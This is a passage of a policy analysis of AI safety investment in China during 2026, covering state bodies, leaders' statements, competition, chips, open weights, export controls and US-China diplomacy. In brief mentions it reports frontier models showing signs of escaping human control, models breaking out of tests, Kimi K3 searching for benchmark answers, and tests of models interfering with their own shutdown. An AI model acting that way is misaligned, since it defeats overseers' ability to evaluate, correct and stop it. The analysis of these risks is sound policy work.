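China has no single state body that tests every frontier model before release. The closest thing it has to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. The association showed few signs of becoming a body that tests models within China.

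The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's think tank CAICT. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety. Singer and his colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to advocate for industrial growth.

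There are no public figures for the association's budget or staff. In 2025 its listed address and telephone number were both at Tsinghua. Several of its members test models, as CAICT does with its safety benchmark, but they could do that without the association. Counting the association's work as well as its members' would count the same people twice.

The association's influence probably comes from its people, who include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. Even so, people who worry about catastrophic risk now have a better platform for persuading officials. As with rural health insurance, this access could matter more than a modest budget.

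The association has no known power to demand access to a model or delay its release. The Cyberspace Administration can delay a public service but tests mainly for content. An official who wanted to know whether an unreleased model could build a pathogen would have to ask the developer or arrange a test at one of the state laboratories.

### What China's leaders have said

Senior leaders have discussed AI risk for some time. In January 2025, one of China's seven top officials warned about unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

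Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 was more specific. A *People's Daily* essay quotes Xi as saying that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity and must always remain under human control. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems. The speech had four main points, and the one on open, innovative development came before the one on risk. Xi also encouraged open-source AI and said AI should serve every industry.

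Two months later, the third edition of TC260's framework repeated Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost word for word. This is good evidence that a leader's words reach the documents developers use, but weaker evidence that they affect spending, because the framework is voluntary and the sentence mentions no budget or agency.

The strongest warning came on 16 November, when the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article under the name Qing Yuan. It said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that in an "intelligence explosion", where AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up, AI could develop goals different from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

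Commentators disagree about how significant this is. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also read the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

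TC260 had described self-improving AI in its framework two months earlier, and a sudden leap in intelligence a year before that, so the translation matters less than it might seem. *Qiushi* brought an idea from technical documents to a much more political readership.

The rest of the article is cautious. It mentions the survival threat in one sentence, in a passage that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Its recommendations include giving industry room to experiment while setting firm red lines, and starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also calls for developing technology for trustworthy AI and risk identification faster. That could justify new research grants, but the article doesn't say who should pay for them or how much.

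On 27 November the journal's website repeated the survival warning in a shorter piece, so the editors were clearly comfortable with it. The most likely effect on investment is indirect, because a professor applying for a grant to study loss of control can now cite the Party's own journal, and an official who approves the grant takes less political risk.

### Will a party that values control pay for safety?

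Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. If so, the Party should have its own reasons to worry about losing control of AI. A system that its operators can't stop would be a source of power outside Party command, and so would a model that lets a small group attack the electricity grid. If leaders came to believe either danger was close, they would make companies spend whatever was needed to prevent it.

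Chatbot regulation supports this argument. China's rules for services like ChatGPT took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022. Companies had to build tests, filters and compliance teams even though Beijing wanted a strong AI industry. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China views the AI race as a decade-long contest, which helps explain why Beijing has tightened regulation and been willing to slow model releases.

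The government still has no binding test for loss of control, however, more than two years after TC260 first described this frontier risk in September 2024. Over the same period, officials published three frameworks, revised the Cybersecurity Law and set up a standards group, so they had chances to add one. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that China's leaders were most immediately concerned with using AI to stimulate growth. If that is still their main concern, they may keep frontier rules voluntary for years while companies spread AI through the economy.

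Part of the delay may come from regulators waiting for better tests of whether a model would resist human control. That explanation is weaker for misuse, because testers can already measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

The Party could also gain control over AI without funding much safety research, by limiting who may use the strongest models, keeping their weights private or putting officials inside the companies. These measures might reduce misuse, but they wouldn't help researchers detect a deceptive model. A government concerned mainly with who controls AI may therefore spend too little on research into whether AI can be controlled at all.

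On present evidence, the growth explanation better fits what the government has done, but the control argument is more useful for predicting how it would respond to a serious incident. Frontier rules will probably tighten slowly through standards unless such an incident happens inside China, in which case the government could attach emergency requirements to the registration system within weeks.

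### The rule that would cost companies most

Four proposals could change what developers have to do.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Likely effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for agent safety and guardrails | Priorities for TC260 in 2026 | More tests before launch, if regulators require them for registration |
| A duty to manage extreme risks | Part of a scholars' model law | Continuous testing, monitoring and technical safeguards |
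| A State Council power to suspend dangerous AI | One scholar's proposal | Little cost until officials use it |
| A risk assessment centre for open-source AI | Two scholars' proposal | Some help with assessments, with most of the cost falling on the state |

The duty to manage extreme risks would require the most new spending. It would cover the model itself throughout its life, whereas registration focuses on the public launch. A developer would need people to test for dangerous abilities during training, study loss of control, monitor agents and prepare for emergencies, and would have to repeat much of this work for every major model. But if the legislature adopted the duty without clear tests or penalties, companies could comply by writing reports instead of doing the work.

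As a rough illustration, if the duty led each of China's nine leading developers to hire 20 more specialists, at the $500,000 per person assumed earlier, the hires would cost $90 million a year. That is more than the $40 million to $80 million estimated for China's entire present effort, and computing power would cost extra. An agent standard that required five more specialists at each company would cost $22.5 million a year.

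On those assumptions, the law would produce four times as much spending as the standard. But the standard is probably more than four times as likely as the law to become compulsory in the next two years, so it probably adds more to expected spending over that period. TC260 already has a working group for the standard, and regulators already have a registration process to attach it to, while the law does not yet have an official draft.

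## Do competition, scarce computing power and open weights hold safety spending back?

Competition probably holds safety spending back more than scarce computing power or open weights do, because a developer that delays a model to test it loses users, while everyone shares the benefit. Chip shortages make testing more expensive, but they don't explain why safety teams are so small. Open weights make some safeguards less valuable, but they also give a careful developer more to do before release.

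### The cost of waiting alone

China had nearly 1,000 large language models by October 2026, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cited, but the field has been thinning out. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects observations for the Asia Society, mostly from visitors to July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. It reports that the exhibition had more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. The remaining developers release new models quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases, or about one every three weeks for each of the nine leading developers, though many were small variants.

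Most of these companies can't rely on comfortable profits at home. Graylin found that Chinese customers pay for AI video, but that text models and general assistants earn little. Growth now comes from abroad, where Chinese models have attracted users partly because they are cheap. Foreign customers who chose a Chinese model for its price can easily switch to another.

An invented example shows why a company in this position might skimp on testing. Suppose another month of tests would cost it $5 million in lost business and prevent $20 million of expected harm. The delay would be worthwhile for society, but most of the harm would fall on strangers, and the company might bear only a tenth of it through penalties and a damaged reputation. By delaying, it would save $2 million and lose $5 million, so it releases the model on time.

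If all its rivals waited too, customers would have no better alternative, and the month's delay might cost the company only $1 million. Every company would then gain from a delay that none would choose alone. A common rule could therefore lead companies to do more safety work than they would voluntarily, even if their managers were no more concerned about the risks.

DeepSeek's release policy may add a smaller incentive of this kind. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with rival models, so it has less work to do if Moonshot publishes a slightly stronger open-weight model first.

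### A researcher's view of the race

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, described the pressure to compete in a blog post on 13 September 2026. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on chips, and he expected AI to do this as well as he could within six months to a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates his explanation of why he kept going. He argued that even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still improve and end his career, and he wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

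Liu's post is good evidence of how the race feels to someone in it, but weaker evidence about safety budgets. He was mourning his craft, not discussing catastrophic risk, and there is no sign that he decides what DeepSeek spends. A manager could still use the same reasoning to cut a month of testing. The post went viral and most comments were supportive, though many readers were responding to his attack on Anthropic.

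Some company leaders seem to be in a similar position. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. But Thorbecke reported that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said recursive self-improvement will need international cooperation to be safe for everyone.

The strongest evidence against this account is that several Chinese developers took more care in the autumn of 2026, while the race was speeding up. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability while competing for the lead among open-weight models. American companies have accepted larger delays. Yicai reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve its safeguards. It also reported that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards.

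Developers can take precautions that slow them down despite competition. But Anthropic and OpenAI are near the front, so they can lose some time without falling behind most of their rivals. A Chinese developer three months behind could use Anthropic's pause to do more testing or to catch up. Huawei's Eric Xu, who wanted Chinese developers to speed up, would presumably prefer that they catch up.

DeepSeek's new policy will be a useful test of whether companies keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests, which Yicai doubts. DeepSeek has separated the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, which should help, but its ethics committee includes product and operations staff as well as safety and legal staff. ChinaTechNews points out that the committee will rely on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish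 its full analysis of safety margins. If a rival's launch were a week away, the committee could decide that a thin margin was enough, and outsiders couldn't check. If DeepSeek withholds a model it could have marketed as the world's best open one, that would be strong evidence that the policy constrains its releases.

### Do stock-market listings help?

A stock market listing can pay for a lot of safety work even if the company spends only a tiny share of the proceeds on it. If a developer raised $1 billion and spent 1% of it on safety, it could employ 20 researchers for a year at the earlier assumption of $500,000 each. That is at least twice the five to ten specialists that a leading Chinese developer is thought to have. Shanghai's STAR Market accepts companies that haven't made a profit, so a start-up can raise this money early.

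The stated plans are mostly about capability, though. Semafor reports that Zhipu intends to spend the proceeds of its domestic listing on developing artificial general intelligence. Once a company is listed, postponing a launch can hurt its share price, which gives managers another reason to keep to the schedule.

*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) suggests a much better outcome, describing a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by Zhipu. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model and might help reveal one that hides its intentions. If Zhipu spent even a tenth of that sum in one year, it would more than double China's total annual safety spending, estimated earlier at $40 million to $80 million excluding computing.

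Spending on this scale should soon be visible in Zhipu's hiring, papers and use of chips. Until it is, it is better to treat the billion dollars as an ambition than to add it to the national total. Interpretability can also help a company improve its models, so some of the money might go to work that Zhipu would have done anyway.

State shareholders matter too. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, and central and local governments are seeking stakes in other start-ups. Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. The first three goals favor fast expansion. The goal of social stability gives officials a reason to fear a serious accident, but probably little reason to pay for research into a danger that may be years away.

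### Do chip shortages crowd out safety tests?

Graylin's contacts in Shanghai said that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance duty, not as a research priority of its own. The developers follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome, and their plans included little work on loss of control. Several people also blamed American limits on chip exports, arguing that a company short of computing power will use less of it for tests and is more likely to cut corners.

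People in the Chinese AI industry have an interest in this argument because they want more chips, but its arithmetic is sound. Suppose a full set of safety tests uses 100 chips for three months, regardless of how many chips the company has.

| Chips available | Chips used for tests | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Halving the number of chips doubles the share that the tests use. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, the tests cost about $440,000 in every row, but a company with fewer chips gives up a larger share of its other work to run them.

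The example also shows the argument's limits, since the tests would be a heavy burden only for the smallest developer in the table. A company with 5,000 chips would still have 98% of them left for everything else. If it also trained half as many models because it had half the chips, it would have fewer to test, and the share of its chips used for testing would stay at 1%.

The quality of Chinese chips may also hold safety work back. Graylin's contacts put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so Chinese companies still train most frontier models on foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. Engineers also spend a lot of time adapting models to Huawei's hardware, and some of them could otherwise be building safety tests.

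Safety tests mostly involve running a finished model many times. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them together, but Graylin thinks this helps much more with training than with the cost of running a model. A switch to Chinese chips could therefore make safety tests more expensive relative to training. Paul Triolo was more optimistic and expected Huawei's system to be useful for running models on a large scale, once leading developers had tried it.

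But a shortage of chips can't explain the small number of safety staff. Hiring safety researchers takes money, and DeepSeek, for one, has been raising plenty of it. The shortage also doesn't explain why so few releases came with safety results. A company that had already run tests could have published the results with almost no extra computing. The same companies still complete the content tests that regulators require.

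Developers have found computing power when they wanted it. Moonshot found enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro's extra training, and ByteDance has promised its new safety team a large amount. Both companies face the same American export controls as their rivals, so small safety teams seem to reflect companies' priorities more than a shortage of chips.

Scarce computing power could become a real limit on safety work later, if safety teams grew large enough for their tests to compete with major training runs for chips. Triolo expected Chinese developers to have more computing power by the end of 2026, from new domestic clusters and from Nvidia chips abroad. If he is right, the next year will be a fair test of the industry's complaint that a lack of chips holds back safety testing. Companies that lacked the chips for safety tests should start running more of them. If nearly all the new capacity goes to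 training and paying customers instead, American negotiators would have little reason to think that selling China more chips would make its models safer.

Sharing the work would also make tests cheaper for small developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs OpenCompass, an evaluation platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and because it trains large models itself, it knows how to test them thoroughly. If it built a good test for deception, ten companies could use it instead of each building their own. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to a private company's model before release, so a developer that didn't want to be tested could refuse.

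### How open weights change what safety money buys

Spending on filters gives an open-weight developer less protection than it gives a closed one. Suppose a filter stops 80% of the attempts at serious misuse made through the developer's website. If every attacker has to use the website, that is 80% of all attempts. If half of the attackers run the downloaded model instead, the filter stops only 40% of all attempts, at the same cost. The true figure would probably be lower, because the most capable attackers would switch first.

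Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Safety money would therefore do more good if developers spent it on removing dangerous training data and testing before release.

Releasing open weights therefore adds work for developers that take severe misuse seriously, because they have to run a second set of tests without filters, as DeepSeek now promises to do. Other developers can publish the weights, leave misuse to the people who run them, and save the cost of monitoring those users. Among companies that have published little about safety, that saving may well be larger than the added cost of testing.

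Open weights also let outsiders do some of the testing. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University examined five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control, according to Thorbecke. DeepSeek makes a similar case for openness, adding that defenders can run a model on their own computers and that others can build safety tools for it. When Chinese researchers do this outside work, it adds to China's total investment. But developers could also come to rely on this free testing, which arrives after release, too late for the model being tested.

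Chinese companies would find it hard to give up open weights for safety's sake. They rely increasingly on foreign customers, many of whom like being able to run models on their own machines. Company leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and said Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mix of open and closed models, which would let companies keep the reach of their open models while keeping their most dangerous or most profitable models closed.

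### The argument over openness in September 2026

Liu's blog post partly defended open models. He wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap because he feared a future in which a few companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had only feeble versions. On this view, keeping weights private is itself a danger. He especially opposed Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI.

The next day, the standards committee TC260 published the third edition of its framework, acknowledging that safeguards on open-weight models are weak. Liu worried about a few people having too much power over AI, while TC260 worried about dangerous abilities spreading to people whom nobody supervises. Both dangers are real. More safety research could reduce the second without worsening the first, whereas closing the weights would reduce the second but worsen the first. On 30 September, Concordia AI published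 an essay on how China weighs the risks and benefits of open models, so the question had not been settled.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads Xi Jinping's July speech as a sign that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the Asia Society report, expects the government to prohibit clear misuse and keep exploring risk tiers and pre-release tests. She considers a blanket ban on open models unlikely. Risk tiers would be better for safety spending than a ban, because they would require companies to test open models, whereas a ban would remove much of the need for those tests.

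### What the export controls change

The export controls that China proposed on 16 October cover 23 AI technologies, including the malware and vulnerability-finding tools mentioned earlier. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry proposed them partly to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register the affected exports since the day of the announcement.

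The ministry's explanation, published by CCTV News, shows that the treatment depends on how a model reaches foreign users.

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Online service, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, with almost no wait |
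| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model installed elsewhere abroad | Within the controls |

Part of this is backwards from a safety point of view, because a Chinese developer that installs a restricted model for one known foreign bank could face more scrutiny than one that publishes its weights for the whole world. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy, since it protects the open releases that have won Chinese companies many users. It does nothing about models that are already public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) drew attention to the timing, as Zhipu had earlier delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights over the model's hacking ability.

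Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models, yet company leaders told Graylin that they felt no pressure to close their models. Graylin suggested that the companies might not have been told, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrower than people assumed. The October proposal fits the last explanation best.

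In its present form, registration will produce little safety work. According to the Commerce Ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), exporters mainly have to state the technology's sender, recipient, destination country and purpose, and the value of the deal. An employee could fill in such a form in an afternoon without testing anything. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing within a week.

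The greater change is that Beijing now has a point at which it can intervene before a company publishes a model. In July, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asked whether Beijing had any way to catch a dangerous model before its weights were released. Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing wasn't cutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could.

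The ministry could use this power to increase safety spending by giving automatic licences only to developers that submit results from testing the model without its filters. DeepSeek already plans to produce such results for its own committee, so it would have little extra work. Rivals that now publish without testing would have to spend money and time on testing too, so DeepSeek would lose fewer users by being careful.

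## Can foreign pressure and diplomacy raise Chinese safety investment?

Foreign governments have probably added little to Chinese safety spending so far. The US–China talks of 2026 produced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but placed no requirements on companies. European law could cost Chinese developers more than the talks have. Shared research makes safety work cheaper, which can make models safer without raising investment.

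### What the two governments agreed

Before 2026 the US and Chinese governments had held only one formal dialogue on AI risks, in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and then the formal discussions stopped.

Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in mid-May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries would set up an AI dialogue but gave no details of its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

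The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September during a round of trade talks in the US, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

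Within a week, Beijing had accepted at least the general idea. After Xi's state visit to Washington, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announced an AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), in The Korea Times, quotes almost the same words from the White House. The White House also said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still says "AI".

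The leaders met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Thorbecke reported that Trump told reporters they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. Trump gave no details, and the Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

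| Talks in 2026 | What both governments confirmed | What only the American side said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They would hold an AI dialogue | It would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| New York, 20 September | They had discussed AI | Each country should warn the other of serious incidents |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue, another exchange in November and an incident channel | Both would say "super intelligence" |
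| Shenzhen, 19 November | They had discussed AI | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

None of this obliges a company to test a model, report an incident or hire anyone. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported that Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expected little change in the competition between companies. They also noted that the proposed alert system had no role for the private sector, although private companies build most of the models.

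### Could the incident channel create work for companies?

A government can only warn about incidents it knows about, and China's existing reporting rules have no clear category for an agent that escapes from a test. To use the channel properly, officials would first have to make developers report such events. If each of China's nine leading developers assigned two people to detecting and investigating them, the work would cost $9 million a year, at the $500,000 per person assumed earlier. That would add 11–23% to the rough estimate of China's current safety investment.

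The channel may need much less than that. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If only threats to national security count, Kimi K3's search for benchmark answers would probably not qualify.

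Earlier hotlines between the two countries also have a poor record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an AI channel could still work without much trust, because the two sides share vulnerabilities. His colleague Xiao Qian has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A channel would help with that problem even if it led to no new safety research.

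Sharing test methods would matter more to developers. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither side's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen mentions such an exchange, and it is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place separately.

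Chinese companies also have little reason to prepare for joint rules that Trump may not want. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### An American label that ignores safety

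Foreign governments can also set conditions for selling in their markets. The US Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited by Maxwell. For example, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Officials reportedly preferred disclosure to a ban, which might have angered Beijing and American businesses.

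A disclosure rule like this would give Chinese developers almost no reason to spend more on safety, because the label would depend on where a model came from, not on how safe it was. Suppose two Chinese companies each earn $30 million a year from American customers, and one of them spends $2 million on outside safety tests. If the label costs each company 10% of that revenue, each loses $3 million, and the one that paid for tests has also spent $2 million.

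Washington could change that by exempting models with good published results from an independent evaluator. The tests would then save the careful company $3 million, so even managers who cared only about money would have reason to pay for them. Officials have shown no sign of considering such an exemption, and it would be hard to defend politically while they describe Chinese models as a threat. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called some of them "dangerous", saying people were using them in cyberattacks.

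The rule might also hurt the developers less than it seems. An American company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers may pay the developer nothing. If that company switched to an American model, the Chinese developer would lose a well-known user and some influence, but no direct income.

### European law asks for the right work

The European Union's AI Act is much closer to a requirement for frontier safety investment. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce any severe risks, secure the model against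 theft and report serious incidents.

Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation rules unless their model poses systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €3 billion for a group with €100 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, for a start-up with €200 million.

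The threat is therefore greatest for ByteDance and Alibaba. Most of their foreign revenue comes from TikTok and online shopping rather than models, but a fine based on worldwide turnover would count all of it. Both also have European businesses they would not want to put at risk in a dispute about one model.

Among the start-ups, MiniMax has the clearest reason to care about foreign rules. It reported before its Hong Kong listing that over 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. Moonshot and Zhipu also sell foreign programmers access to their models, and that income matters more to them than it would to Alibaba. Tencent has a large games business abroad, but like Alibaba it makes most of its money in China.

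DeepSeek is the hardest to influence this way. It gives its weights away, so other companies can host the model in Europe and keep the income. The Commission could fine DeepSeek, but it would struggle to collect from a company with few assets in Europe, and it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

There is little evidence yet that the law has changed what Chinese developers do. None was among the first companies to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these duties, in August 2025. Tencent's 81-page card for Hy4 includes outside tests of severe risks, the kind of evidence a European regulator would want, but Tencent could have had several other reasons to publish the card.

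Foreign business customers could make the rules more effective. To meet its legal duties, a European bank that builds a product on a Chinese model needs the developer's documentation, and it can refuse to buy without it. But the bank will mostly ask about reliability, privacy and security, as Chinese customers do. It has more reason to ask for tests of severe misuse if a regulator might restrict the model, because a restriction would force it to rebuild its product on another one.

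### Shared methods can reduce the bill

Contact between researchers doesn't depend on agreement between Trump and Xi. On their trip to OpenAI's offices, Concordia AI's staff also met technology companies in New York and Washington and spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, Maxwell reports. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development if the US did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

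Those conversations may help each side predict the other's behaviour, but a test that another company can run is more directly useful. Xiao Qian considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises that simulate AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include red-teaming and incident-reporting methods, provided both sides share them and China doesn't have to accept American definitions of risk.

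Cheaper safety methods can increase testing without increasing investment. Suppose building and running a test for deception costs a company $1 million per model, so it tests one model a year. An American laboratory then publishes its method, and the cost falls to $100,000 per model. If the company now tests five models a year, it does five times as much testing for half the money. Its spending would rise only if it tested more than ten.

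Publishing a safety test can also increase spending. A company that knows of no good test for deception may spend nothing on the problem because it can't see what its money would buy. A published test could lead it to spend its first $100,000, and a bad result might persuade it to spend much more on fixing the model. So the effect depends on whether companies do so little because the work is expensive or because they don't know where to start.

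Some methods are risky to share. A set of realistic hacking tasks with automatic scoring can measure whether a model is dangerous, but a developer can also use it to train a model to hack better. Tests of whether a model interferes with its own shutdown are less useful for building a weapon, so they would be better to share first. They also cover loss of control, where Chinese developers' safety scores have been stagnating.

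### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. Before the May summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith unless the US first increased its lead. He thinks China's leaders see safety talks as a way to get American technology and worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing a model.

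McGuire's best evidence is the 2024 dialogue. The US sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about limits on chip exports. He also points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments. They signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of the crisis, but China's leaders have had no comparable scare over AI.

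McGuire wants the US to close the gaps in its export controls. He thinks this could widen its AI lead over China from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. In his view, China would then have more to fear from American AI and might accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. He would still hold talks with China, but only about safety, and would not negotiate over chip controls.

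The US has partly followed this advice. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the September talks had excluded export controls on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. But the US still allows sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but powerful chip. Bessent said China had ordered few of them, which suggests that blocking these sales would give the US less leverage than McGuire would hope.

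McGuire is writing about international agreements, and his plan could reduce Chinese companies' safety spending. For example, if Moonshot's models fell 18 months behind the best closed ones, the company would have 15 months to spare under its three-month rule and could do much less to limit them. Weaker Chinese models would also be less dangerous, so maximum pressure might reduce the risk as well as the investment.

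### When safety sounds like containment

The argument against foreign pressure is that it gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust the whole subject of AI safety. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a widely discussed essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety. Lim and Kok reported that he also described China getting ahead in AI as a serious threat to America and everyone else. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that Amodei wanted everyone to slow down while America stayed ahead.

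Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, though she names none of them. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". McGuire recommends seeking something close to such an advantage.

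But resentment of American pressure hasn't stopped Chinese institutions from discussing the same dangers. The Party journal *Qiushi* warned in November that AI might threaten human survival. Two days after Amodei's essay, the standards committee TC260 published a framework that described models breaking out of tests. TC260 must have written most of the framework before the essay appeared, so it wasn't responding to him. Still, officials evidently felt free to publish it while their government was arguing with Washington.

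Beijing's reaction seems to depend on what comes with the warning. It will say that humans must control AI, which doesn't set it back in the AI race, but it objects when the same concern is used to justify limits on Chinese chips or companies. Cai Cuihong made a similar distinction in May, when she said AI security shouldn't become an all-purpose excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

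### What the companies did before and after

Chinese developers' record doesn't fit either side of this dispute well. Two months after the May agreement to hold talks, Moonshot released Kimi K3 with weak protection against misuse. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, before Bessent had proposed the alert system. Most other visible steps came after the September summit, including ByteDance's new safety department, Moonshot's removal of hacking data, Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's risk policy.

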